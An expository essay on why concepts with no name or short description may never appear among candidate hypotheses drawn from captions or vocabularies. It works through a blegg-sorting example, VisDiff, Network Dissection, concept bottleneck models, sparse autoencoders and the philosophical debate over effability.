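# Concepts without names and the limits of hypotheses drawn from language

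## Hypotheses drawn from captions and vocabularies

A concept is a way of grouping or scoring cases that someone can apply to new cases. To teach a machine learning system a concept, people label examples, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels. The examples rarely determine which concept the people had in mind. One remedy is for the system to list the concepts that fit the labels and ask a person to choose. Many methods fill their hypothesis space, the set of concepts they can consider, with words from image captions, a fixed vocabulary or a language model's descriptions. An unnamed concept, one with no established word or short phrase, may then never reach the list, even if people use it easily and a longer description of it exists.

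### One set of labels, many concepts

A factory trains a sorting machine on two heaps of objects. Those in the "keep" heap are all blue, egg-shaped and furred, while those in the "discard" heap are all red, cubic and smooth. The machine learns to separate the heaps without error. The conveyor then brings a red, furred egg, followed by a blue, furred cube.

The variables b, e and f stand for blue, egg-shaped and furred, and each equals 1 when an object has the feature and 0 when it lacks it. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of object. Training covered two of them, with (1,1,1) labeled "keep" and (0,0,0) labeled "discard". The other six are unlabeled, so 2⁶ = 64 different yes/no concepts fit the training data perfectly, including "blue" and "at least two of the three". If graded scores are allowed, infinitely many more concepts fit, because any weighted sum of b, e and f whose weights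 add up to 1 gives every kept object a score of 1 and every discarded object a score of 0.

Suppose the woman who labelled the heaps judges these objects by a quality she learned from handling thousands of them and never had to name. Her judgment can be written as the score 0.5f + 0.3e + 0.2b, in which fur (f) counts most and colour (b) least. She keeps any object that scores above 0.6.

| New object | "Blue" | "Egg-shaped" | "Furred" | Her score | Her verdict |
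|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red furred egg | discard | keep | keep | 0.8 | keep |
| Blue furred cube | keep | discard | keep | 0.7 | keep |
| Blue smooth egg | keep | keep | discard | 0.5 | discard |
| Red furred cube | discard | discard | keep | 0.5 | discard |
| Red smooth egg | discard | keep | discard | 0.3 | discard |
| Blue smooth cube | keep | discard | discard | 0.2 | discard |

"Furred" matches her judgment on five of the six new kinds, and the other two words match it on three each. If she has to choose which of the three words she meant, she will honestly choose "furred", and the machine will then keep every red furred cube.

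In this toy version, a patient speaker could still express her rule as "furred, and either egg-shaped or blue." But real features come in degrees. Once the machine measures shade, elongation and depth of fur, her boundary is a tilted plane through a three-dimensional space, and a phrase of ordinary length will misclassify some objects. She can't give the exact formula instead, because she doesn't know it.

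The original version of the factory, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries* (Read the Sequences), sorts blue furred eggs ("bleggs") from smooth red cubes ("rubes") for the metal inside. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, compared with 95% of purple ones and 92% of hard ones. Each visible feature is evidence about a hidden one, so a weighting like the labeller's could arise this way. Yudkowsky's sorter can ask what the label is for and be told "vanadium", but the woman with the two heaps has no word that would answer that question.

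### Describe, propose, score

A text-anchored proposer is a method that takes its candidate concepts from captions, a vocabulary or generated descriptions. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a clear example, VisDiff, a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ.

VisDiff begins by turning pictures into text. It samples 20 images from each set, and BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, generates a caption for each. GPT-4 then receives the two batches of captions, without the images, and proposes differences in plain English, such as "people posing for a picture". The program repeats this on fresh samples and pools the proposals. Scoring comes last and goes back to the images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned to place an image and a fitting text close together in one numerical space.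 CLIP converts each image x and each candidate description y into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$v(x,y) = \frac{e_x \cdot e_y}{\|e_x\|\,\|e_y\|}$$

A candidate does well if its scores tend to be higher in one set than in the other. VisDiff measures this as the probability that a random image from the first set scores higher than a random image from the second. A value of 1 means the scores separate the sets perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

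For the factory's heaps, the captions would be something like "a fuzzy blue egg" and "a smooth red cube", and the candidates would be "blue objects", "egg-shaped objects" and "fuzzy objects". With a good encoder, all of them would score close to 1, because these features always occur together in training. Scoring can rule out bad candidates but can't choose among those that fit equally well, so someone has to ask the labeller.

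Some methods don't use captions. Dunlap and colleagues describe an earlier program, GS-CLIP, that retrieves differences from a prepared bank of phrases. Generating candidates is more flexible than looking them up, and newer work still pairs a proposer with a scoring step. *RadDiff* (2026) adapts this design to sets of radiology images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to driving scenes, using a newer encoder for scoring and a proposer that works from image patches instead of captions.

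Candidates drawn from captions and vocabularies are appealing because people can read them. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but was later found to be detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. "Chest drain" is an ordinary phrase, and a radiologist who saw it on a list with "collapsed lung" would have quickly spotted the problem. The same applies to the paper's hypothetical classifier that is trained only on images of wolves on snow and foxes on grass, and learns to tell white from green.

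Readable candidates can also point to things that nobody had thought to check. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did 11 to 14% worse on a later replica, and the reasons had remained unclear. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two collections, the top-ranked description was "photos taken from Instagram". They conjecture that some of the drop occurred because the replica's photographs were slightly later.

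On the 50 hardest of 187 test pairs, VisDiff's top candidate for the difference received 61% of the available credit, and the best of its top five received 80%. These figures don't show how well the method finds unnamed concepts, because the differences it was tested on had already been put into words. For most of the benchmark, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences and the researchers then fetched matching images from Bing. The remaining pairs came from existing collections whose categories already had labels, such as "cartoon" or "at dusk".

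Dunlap and colleagues accept that captioning may lose information, and argue that the language model's reasoning makes up for it. That seems fair for differences that the captions describe. But reasoning can only combine what the captions contain, so GPT-4 cannot recover how deep the fur is if no caption describes it.

### Concepts as directions

A neural network does not have to store its concepts as words. For each input, every unit in a layer outputs a number called its activation, so a layer of d units turns the input into a point in d-dimensional space. A concept vector is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent a concept.

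One way to find such a direction is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, presented in a 2022 keynote. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), people supply example images of a concept, such as "striped", and the researchers pass them through the network to obtain a vector for stripes. They can then test whether the network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to that vector.

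To score a new case against a concept vector, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the vector and adds the results. The labeller does the same arithmetic when she applies the direction (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (b, e, f), and the direction would give the same score if it had no name.

All this assumes that concepts correspond to straight lines in activation space. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) relied on this assumption to look for new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero. They call it a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and concede that they may miss concepts that are represented nonlinearly.

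TCAV needs examples that somebody has already grouped, often under a word, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns a set of features and rewrites the activations for each input as a combination of a few of them. A person or a language model may then try to name a feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it strongly have in common.

### Why a concept may be missing from the list

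When the intended concept fails to turn up among the candidates, a missing word is only one possible reason.

A concept can lack a name and still be easy to describe. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes it as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in a social context, which conveys most of the meaning. "Furred, and either egg-shaped or blue" also describes a concept with no name. A proposer that generates whole phrases might produce that description, but one that picks from a list of single words will not.

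Having a name is different from having a short description. The name "Anna" picks out one face for everyone who knows her, but no sentence of reasonable length would let a stranger find her in a crowd. When the features come in degrees, the labeller's concept has neither a name nor a short description. It may still have a long description, as Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words might describe any concept, though at a cumbersome length.

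Sometimes the encoder fails to match an accurate description to the right cases. CLIP is sensitive to writing inside pictures, and Dunlap and colleagues mention that it will misclassify an apple with the text "iPod" on it as an iPod. This can happen even when "apple" is on the list of candidate descriptions.

The model may also not represent the concept at all, so that nothing in its activations varies with it. If the sorting machine has a black-and-white camera, a certain red and a certain blue can come out as the same grey. No direction in the machine's activations will then separate an egg of that red from an otherwise identical egg of that blue, even though "blue" is among the most common words in English.

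These conditions can occur together, but they need different fixes. A new word would help with *gezelligheid* but not with the grey camera, which needs a colour sensor. A few photographs can identify Anna when a description can't. The apple needs a better encoder, or a concept vector fitted to labelled apples instead of the text score.

Concept vectors also offer a rough test of whether a model represents a concept, regardless of how the encoder handles the concept's name. If a direction fitted to labelled examples correctly sorts held-out examples, the model represents something close to the concept, or at least something that correlates with it in those examples. A failed test is weaker evidence, because the model may represent the concept in a form that no single direction captures.

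### Human concepts and machine concepts

Kim pictures the relation between people and machines as two overlapping circles. Schut and colleagues use H, roughly, for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. M∩H is what both have, H−M is what only people have, and M−H is what only machines have.

Kim's standard example of M−H is move 37 in the second game of Go that AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Kim (2023) writes in *Alignment and Interpretability* that players might be able to explain the move in retrospect, in pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. Her example of H−M is a value that people care about but machines have no vocabulary to express.

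One surprising move is weak evidence for a concept. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept behind the move, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that superhuman performance can come from sheer computing power. Hewitt and colleagues explicitly start from the premise that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They also expect overlapping concepts to match imperfectly, so that a network's version of "sentiment", for example, would probably differ from the human one when inspected.

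In her 2023 talk, Kim uses the circles to stand for vocabularies and the concepts that people can describe with them. This suits her argument for a richer language between people and machines, but it obscures the case that matters most for a text-anchored proposer, which is a concept that lies in both circles but has no word. The quality that the labeller goes by belongs to H, since she applies it every day, but no language has a word for it. The sorting machine might well have a direction for it, which would put it in M∩H, but it would still be missing from the list of candidates because the proposer draws that list from words.

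The circles can also change. An ontological shift is a change in the basic categories of an agent's model of the world, as when physicists replaced Aristotle's elements and natural motions with Newton's force and mass. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the resulting breakdown of old concepts "model splintering". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places ontological shifts at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes, such as the arrival of a red furred egg on the conveyor.

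## How a vocabulary limits the hypotheses a system can consider

A program that chooses among candidate meanings can only return one of those candidates. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) tests what happens when the correct meaning is not among them, using an invented world small enough to check every answer. The world has 32 scenes, which differ in shape, colour, motion and number of objects. A speaker describes the scenes in a made-up language, and a learner tries to work out what each word means. The learner starts with 32 hypotheses, each consisting of one feature ("red") or two together ("red and fast"), and rules out those that conflict with the speaker's usage.

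Two of the words had meanings outside this list. The speaker said "gumo" for an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles, and "nur" whenever a scene had more objects than the one before it. The learner found neither meaning in any of 30 runs, and left both words unresolved rather than settling on a wrong meaning.

The factory's two heaps give no such warning that the labeller's own concept is missing, because all three words on the list fit them.

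Cordella and Cappelli left their two meanings out on purpose. Ordinary language supplies far more than 32 candidates, so it is less obvious that language would leave out anything that matters.

### More splits than captions

Suppose a proposer has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and writes captions of ten words. The number of possible captions is at most

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47},$$

and most of these are gibberish. Now take 200 images and put each one in either the "keep" heap or the "discard" heap. There are

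$$2^{200} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$$

ways to do this. Even if every string of words meant something, and no two strings picked out the same split, the captions would cover only about one split in 16 trillion.

This proves little by itself, because almost none of these splits would interest anyone. A typical split looks as random as 200 coin tosses. Most aren't concepts in the sense used here, because a list of which images belong in which group gives no way to classify a 201st image.

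The result also depends on the ten-word limit. Thirteen-word captions would outnumber the splits. With more images, the splits would outnumber the captions again, but allowing about one extra word for every 15 added images would be enough to match them, at least if every string of words counts as a caption.

For concepts like the labeller's tilted plane, the captions win easily. By a standard formula in geometry, the number of ways a plane can divide 200 points in three dimensions is at most

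$$2\left[\binom{199}{0}+\binom{199}{1}+\binom{199}{2}+\binom{199}{3}\right] = 2{,}627{,}200.$$

The same vocabulary yields 2.5 billion two-word captions, more than enough to give each of these splits its own. Counting captions can't establish whether English actually has a short phrase for the labeller's plane.

### Phrases that exist but never come up

A phrase can also exist without a proposer ever writing it. As a simple model, suppose that each proposal has a 1/1000 chance of containing any particular word that the concept requires, independently of the other words. If the concept requires k words and the proposer makes n proposals, the chance that at least one proposal contains all of them is

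$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{k}\right)^{n}.$$

| Words the concept requires | Chance of finding it in 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in a trillion |

The system would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ proposals to have an even chance of finding the five-word concept, which would take 22 years at a million proposals a second. The language can express the concept, but in practice the system would never propose it. If the language had a single word for the concept, and that word came up as often as the others, the system would have a 63% chance of finding it within a thousand proposals.

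The same thing happens with computer programs. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing programs, looks for pieces of code that recur in its solutions, and saves them as new functions. After six rounds, it could sort a list of numbers with five function calls, one of them to a saved function that picks out the nth largest number in a list. It found this program in under ten minutes. The same program can be written in the functions the system started with, but it takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

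By one estimate, the difficulty of the search is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions with a high probability at each step. Saving a function makes programs shorter but adds one more option at each step. This works even if the function has no English name, as long as it is part of the language that the system searches.

The probability argument is weak because it treats proposals as blind, independent draws. A good proposer looks at the examples first, which makes the right words more likely. A thousand proposals find the five-word concept about 1% of the time if each word has a 1/10 chance, and almost always if each has a 1/2 chance.

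In Cordella and Cappelli's experiment, the learner's success depended heavily on the source of its hypotheses. In a second version, they gave a language model the record of scenes and utterances and let it suggest rules outside the original 32. A script then checked the suggestions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 proposing rules, the learner worked out "nur" in 10 of 30 runs and "gumo" in only one. With the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, it worked out "nur" in 28 runs and "gumo" in 15. The learner succeeded in every run when it used a list that the researchers had extended by hand to 537 hypotheses, which contained both meanings.

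Sonnet's success rate on "nur" went from 30% to 0% to 90% as the researchers revised the prompt and the code that read its answers, without changing the model. Both rules were short, and the models could write them in the required formal language, so the experiment tested concepts missing from a list. The models might do much worse on a concept with no short description.

A language model's proposals can also vary less than random guesses would. Hewitt and colleagues asked the language model Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Uniformly random guesses would have a 69% chance of finding it within ten attempts and over 99% within 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was about 20% even after 100 attempts. A thousand proposed descriptions could similarly contain only a few different ideas.

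The figure of 1/1000 is only an illustration, and there is no reason to expect one fixed rate per word across models and subjects. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) trained language models on datasets with a controlled share of facts that occur exactly once, and concluded that this share is a key factor in a model's capacity for discovery. For real proposers, the chance of hitting on a description still tends to fall quickly as the description gets longer, unless something in the examples points towards it.

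### The part of a concept vector that words miss

The third argument concerns the vectors that encoders such as CLIP produce from descriptions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that such a vector works as a linear classifier for images. It is therefore the same kind of object as a concept vector, and one can measure the angle between the two.

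Take the concept vector

$$c = 0.8\,t + 0.6\,u,$$

where t and u both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The vector t lies in the span of the available text embeddings, which means that some weighted sum of them produces it. The vector u is at right angles to every one of them. The squared length of c is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest that text can come to c is t, with a cosine of 0.8, and this leaves 0.36, or 36% of the squared length, unexplained.

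How much harm this does depends on the new cases. Consider two images whose vectors differ only along u:

| Image vector | Score on the concept c | Score on the best text match t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8t + 0.6u | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8t − 0.6u | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The concept clearly separates these images, but t gives them the same score, as does every other description in the span. The error rate on new cases depends on how those cases differ, so the 36% does not measure it. If they all differ in this way, the best description does no better than chance, even if it was perfect in training because t and u always rose and fell together. If they differ only along t, the best description makes no mistakes. Between these extremes, if the cases scatter evenly in every direction around a midpoint and the boundaries of both rules pass through it, the concept and the best description disagree on about 20%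 of cases.

Wang and Guo (2026), in *GR4CIL*, state the general result for image classifiers built on CLIP. Let W be the ideal linear classifier and P the projection onto the span of the text embeddings for the class names. The best classifier within that span is PW, and its error is

$$\|(I-P)W\|_F^2,$$

the squared size of whatever the projection removes. They also prove a lower bound on this error, based on how many independent directions the names supply. The bound will often be zero, because a linear classifier for ten classes uses at most ten independent directions and ten class names will usually supply ten. The names may still point the wrong way, but only measurement can show by how much.

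Their span also covers only the class names for one task. The unexplained part may disappear if the vocabulary is a whole language. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) points out that the world contains far more object concepts than CLIP's vectors have dimensions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words could likewise easily span a space of several hundred dimensions. Then no u would exist, and every concept vector would exactly equal some weighted sum of word vectors.

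This is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument, but nobody could use a weighted sum of several hundred words as a description. The factory example has the same difficulty with only three words. "Blue", "egg-shaped" and "furred" span the whole space of features, so the labeller's direction (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is exactly a weighted sum of them. But the best single word, "furred", has a cosine of 0.81 with her direction and leaves 34% of the direction's squared length unexplained. A text-anchored proposer depends on how close a description of readable length can come to the direction, and the span gives only an upper limit on that.

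Methods that break image embeddings down into words face this trade-off. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rebuilds each embedding from a few one- or two-word concepts with no negative weights. This requires the concepts to cover the space of possible image embeddings, but the researchers found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate cones. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) acknowledges that some concepts may be absent from the vocabulary or hard to describe in text, and leaves modelling the unexplained part of the embedding to future work. Some of that part may be noise or details such as lighting, so its size alone doesn't show how many concepts the vocabulary lacks.

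### Can language express everything?

People can keep combining words, beyond single words or ten-word captions, until they have said what they mean. If language can express any thought in this way, a vocabulary may not seem to limit anything.

In 1972, the American philosopher of language Jerrold Katz formulated the principle of effability, which holds that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, where a proposition is the meaning of a sentence. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds surprisingly little argument for it in Katz's work. Katz appealed to the experience of speakers, who almost always find a suitable sentence and who blame themselves, not the language, when they can't. He added that any weaker principle would be arbitrary without evidence of a limit on what language can express. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that everyone has had thoughts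 they could express only very imperfectly, and asked how Katz could know that the fault lay with the speaker.

The principle that every language can express every proposition is hard to test. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) defends it on the grounds that a single counterexample would refute it and nobody has yet produced a successful one. Linguists have looked for counterexamples in sentences that can't be translated into some other language. One study reports, for example, that Nez Perce, a Native American language, has no way of expressing "must". Enos concludes that such cases severely undermine Katz's exact formulation, though slightly weaker versions may survive. But no number of failed translations can settle the matter, because a language has infinitely many sentences and the right translation may be very long.

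Even if Katz's principle of effability is true, the counting argument and the probability argument can both still hold. The principle concerns the sentences that a language contains, and Katz accepted that a real speaker may fail to express a thought that is too long or complicated. Enos adds that a translation need not be short or natural, and considers how to translate "The cube root of ten is not a rational number" into a language that has no words for numbers. An ideal translator could build up the whole numbers by repeating an expression for a single thing, and define everything else from there. The result would be extremely long and of no practical use. A proposer that writes ten-word captions could not produce it, and one that makes a thousand random attempts almost certainly wouldn't.

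Real speakers usually take the shorter route of borrowing a word. Warlpiri, an Australian language, traditionally had no number words, and its speakers borrowed the English ones when they became part of the money economy. Some defenders of effability count such borrowing as part of a language's power. The linguist Roman Jakobson held that any language can convey all cognitive experience, but he allowed for loanwords and neologisms where the existing vocabulary falls short. According to Enos, most defenders of universal translation also let languages add words. That version of the principle does not apply to a proposer whose vocabulary is fixed.

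An English sentence can state the labeller's rule exactly and still be of little help, because she doesn't know the sentence. Once someone has defined the measurements, her rule is "Give fur a weight of 0.5, shape 0.3 and colour 0.2, and keep anything above 0.6", but a proposer would have to come up with that for her. There are more real numbers than sentences, so not every possible weight can be stated exactly. This objection hardly matters for sorting eggs and cubes, since rounding the weights to a few decimal places would change almost none of the verdicts. Katz faced a similar objection about facts concerning the real numbers, and replied that his principle covers the meanings of sentences, not facts.

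A further problem arises if a machine has concepts that humans lack. Katz believed that creatures with greater mental powers could use English to express propositions beyond human grasp. Hofweber (2018) asks in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* whether some truths are beyond anything that beings like us can think or say. Even if Katz is right, a sentence that no human can grasp would be useless on a list from which a human has to choose.

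Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that we already have all the words we need and should just write longer descriptions. They reply that long descriptions, even where they exist, are unwieldy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Chess players would have the same trouble without "fork" and "pin". This is part of their case for training language models on new words.

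On its own, this reply is about convenience. Someone who needs a concept only once can use a clumsy paragraph, and a language model can read one in an instant. The reply is stronger if long descriptions are also harder to find by search. A new word shortens the description of its own concept and of every concept that builds on it, much as saving a function for the nth largest number helped DreamCoder find a program for sorting. Even so, this doesn't show that any concept is impossible to find using existing words, because a good enough proposer might write the long description on its first attempt.

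Even if an accurate description is on the list, the scoring step could rank it below a worse one. Language builds new meanings with words such as "not" and "neither", but an encoder's vectors may not combine in the same way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines what these words add to the text embeddings of image-and-text encoders like CLIP. "Not" adds a weak signal in the right direction, while "neither ... nor" adds a strong but inverted signal that favours the wrong images.

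Finally, the person choosing a description has to recognise the right one. If the labeller's exact formula appeared beside "furred", she couldn't confirm it by reading it. She would have to see an object that the two descriptions sort differently, such as a red furred cube, and decide whether to keep the object.

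## What caption-based and vocabulary-based methods miss in practice

Suppose someone photographs objects of all eight kinds, sorts the photographs by the labeller's verdicts, and gives the two sets to VisDiff, a 2023 program that captions images and asks GPT-4 how the captions differ. The captions can miss her concept if they describe every furred object as "a fuzzy toy", however deep its fur. Dunlap and colleagues report a similar failure in which VisDiff missed the difference between cupcakes topped with buttercream and cupcakes topped with fondant because the captions were too generic, even though both toppings have ordinary names.

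BLIP-2's captions averaged about 41 characters, while those of another model, LLaVA-1.5, averaged about 391. Using the longer captions lowered the top candidate's score on the 50 hardest pairs from 61% to 51%. The researchers also tried skipping captions and showing a grid of 40 images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. This scored higher than captions on the easiest pairs (95% against 88%) but slightly lower on the hardest (57% against 61%). They attributed the weaker results to visual detail lost in shrinking so many images into one.

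The instructions to GPT-4 narrow the list further. GPT-4 proposes ten differences in each of three rounds, so the list has at most 30 candidates. The prompt allows only one concept per line and gives examples of how to shorten entries, such as changing "household object" followed by three examples in brackets to "household objects". These rules keep the candidates readable but discourage combined descriptions such as "furred, and either egg-shaped or blue".

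The scoring step can rank a correct candidate too low. CLIP often underrates descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" because it is poor at judging location. When one set showed birds in the sky and the other showed airplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than the more accurate "birds in flight".

One application of VisDiff, finding what makes photographs memorable, comes closer to an unnamed concept. The word "memorable" provides little guidance on what a captioner should describe. Dunlap and colleagues compared the most memorable quarter of a large collection with the least memorable quarter and kept the top 25 descriptions for each, including "tattoos on human skin" and "serene beach settings". They then used CLIP to match each test image to the closest of the 50 descriptions, and this match predicted whether the image was memorable with 89.8% accuracy. Fifty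 short phrases can therefore capture most of a distinction that no single one of them describes. But a system that asks people to pick one meaning from a list would never offer all fifty as a single option.

### Labelling units from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from the other end, with a fixed list of labels and a network to apply them to. They assembled over a thousand visual concepts, each corresponding to an English word, along with images in which labels mark where each concept appears. For each unit k in an image-recognition network, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. The regions above that level form the unit's mask M, which they compared with the labelled regions L for each concept c:

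$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This score is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers, both summed over all the relevant images. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that scores above 0.04 for several concepts gets the label of the highest-scoring one.

A unit could be active on exactly the objects the labeller would keep. If all eight kinds of object are equally common and equally large, three kinds activate the unit, and all three are among the four furred kinds. "Furred" therefore scores 0.75, while "blue" and "egg-shaped" score 0.4 each. The unit gets the label "furred" with a score far above the threshold, and nothing in the result indicates that the label is wrong.

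A unit that matches nothing on the list gets no label and adds nothing to the network's interpretability score. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that this will happen even if people would understand the unit's concept.

Bau and colleagues also asked human raters to judge Network Dissection's labels for units in a scene-recognition network. For 57 of the 96 units in the lowest layer, raters agreed with descriptions people had written earlier. Among these units, a second group of raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of Network Dissection's labels. In the fifth layer the figures were 91% and 71%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the lowest layer to the limited choice of colours and textures on their list. English was adequate for those 57 units, since people had already described them. The remaining 39 are more ambiguous, because some may respond to a pattern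 nobody has named and others to no coherent pattern.

Another experiment applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the fifth layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Yet the rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same predictions. The number of labelled units is therefore a poor measure of how much a network represents. The result also suggests that directions matching an English word are unusual, although a random mixture of units need not represent a useful concept.

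### Bottlenecks and the channels around them

A concept bottleneck model builds the list of concepts into the network. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe it as two functions. The first, f, converts an input x into scores for the listed concepts, and the second, g, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat{y} = g(f(x))$$

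An early concept bottleneck model graded disease in knee X-rays using concepts such as "joint space", which doctors also look for. Experts originally chose the concepts, but in newer versions a language model proposes them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the expert or the language model still has to know the concepts beforehand. A bottleneck model that gets its concepts from a language model therefore has the same limitation as any other method that relies on text to propose concepts.

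Such a model can represent the labeller's concept even if that concept isn't on the list. If the list contains "blue", "egg-shaped" and "furred", and she has labelled all eight kinds of object, g can learn to weight them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The model's predictions will then be right, and anyone can read her rule from the weights. If the language model left "furred" off the list, a rule based on the other two concepts can get at most five of the eight kinds right, which is no better than discarding everything.

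If the concept list is poor, a network's concept scores may come to carry information unrelated to the named concepts, which Sinha and Zhang call concept leakage. For instance, a network might give blue objects a "blue" score of 0.91 if they are smooth and 0.97 if they are furred. The function g could then use the second decimal place to detect fur, which would improve accuracy but make the score's name misleading. Names can also be unreliable in other ways. Sinha and Zhang cite a study by Raman and colleagues, who covered the part of an image that contained a concept and found that bottleneck models still produced values for it.

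One explanation for leakage is that the listed concepts have too little room for the information in an image. Some designers therefore add a residual channel, which carries information from the input to the prediction without passing through the listed concepts:

$$\hat{y} = g(f(x), r(x))$$

Sinha and Zhang describe several versions, including extra concepts that the network learns without labels, and a side-channel that lets the model predict from the image as well as from the concepts.

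The size of the residual, which can be measured by how much accuracy the model gains from the channel, depends on the examples as well as on what the vocabulary lacks. If the list contains only "blue" and "egg-shaped", the channel adds nothing on the labeller's original two heaps, because "blue" alone separates them perfectly. On all eight kinds, it can raise the model's accuracy from five out of eight to eight out of eight. A residual of zero therefore doesn't show that the list is complete, because the examples may not include any cases where a missing concept matters.

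A large residual also doesn't show that a concept has no name. Here the residual channel carries fur, and adding the word "furred" to the list would make the channel unnecessary. A channel can also carry a shortcut, like the chest drains, or duplicate information that the listed concepts already provide. If it duplicates information, switching it off would damage a model that relies on it, even though a model trained without it might do just as well. Comparing two separately trained models, one with the channel and one without, gives a fairer estimate of what the list lacks. Someone still has to look at the cases where the channel changes the answer to find out what the missing information is.

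### Learning features first and naming them afterwards

HypotheSAEs, a program that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, puts its hypotheses into words only at the last step. It looks for what in a collection of texts predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It first converts each text into a vector and trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. It then uses a regression to select a small number of the autoencoder's features that predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that activate each selected feature with texts that do not, and describes the difference.

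On three real datasets, 45 of the program's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method tested. It found, for example, that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more engagement and those with a question for the reader got less.

Peng and colleagues, several of whom also developed HypotheSAEs, argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering "unknown" concepts, meaning that the researcher could not have said in advance which concept would answer the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but the researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks. They also define a concept by its description in natural language, so their evidence doesn't show that the method can find a concept that nobody can describe.

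A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that have no single word. One feature from a set of speeches in the US Congress was described as "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the outputs of chatbots and reports hypotheses as whole sentences. One describes a polite offer of further help, often at the end of a response and sometimes after the chatbot has declined a request. English has no word for this, and a list of concepts written in advance would probably not include it.

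Trouble arises when a feature predicts the outcome but has no good description. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. Movva and colleagues measure how well each predicts an outcome Y between 0 and 1 by the difference in the average outcome:

$$S(Z) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\right|$$

They prove that

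$$S(\hat{Z}) \geq S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 10% of headlines, and 60% of those headlines do well compared with 30% of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.3. If recall and precision are both 0.8, δ is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and the description is guaranteed a difference of at least 0.08. If both are 0.6, δ is about 0.44 and no difference is guaranteed, although the feature predicts as well as before.

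Movva and colleagues note that a feature may have a bad description because no good one exists or because the language model failed to find it. In the usual check, according to Peng and colleagues, a language model marks which texts fit the description, and researchers compare its marks with the feature's activations. This does not distinguish between the two explanations, because a feature that tracks the labeller's quality perfectly could get the same low score as one that responds to unrelated texts.

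HypotheSAEs outputs descriptions, so a feature that is hard to put into words would reach the user only under a poor label. Some of the 15 hypotheses that were not significant may come from such features, or their features may have had little connection with the outcome. A researcher who keeps a poorly labeled feature can still use it to score new texts and look at the ones that activate it most.

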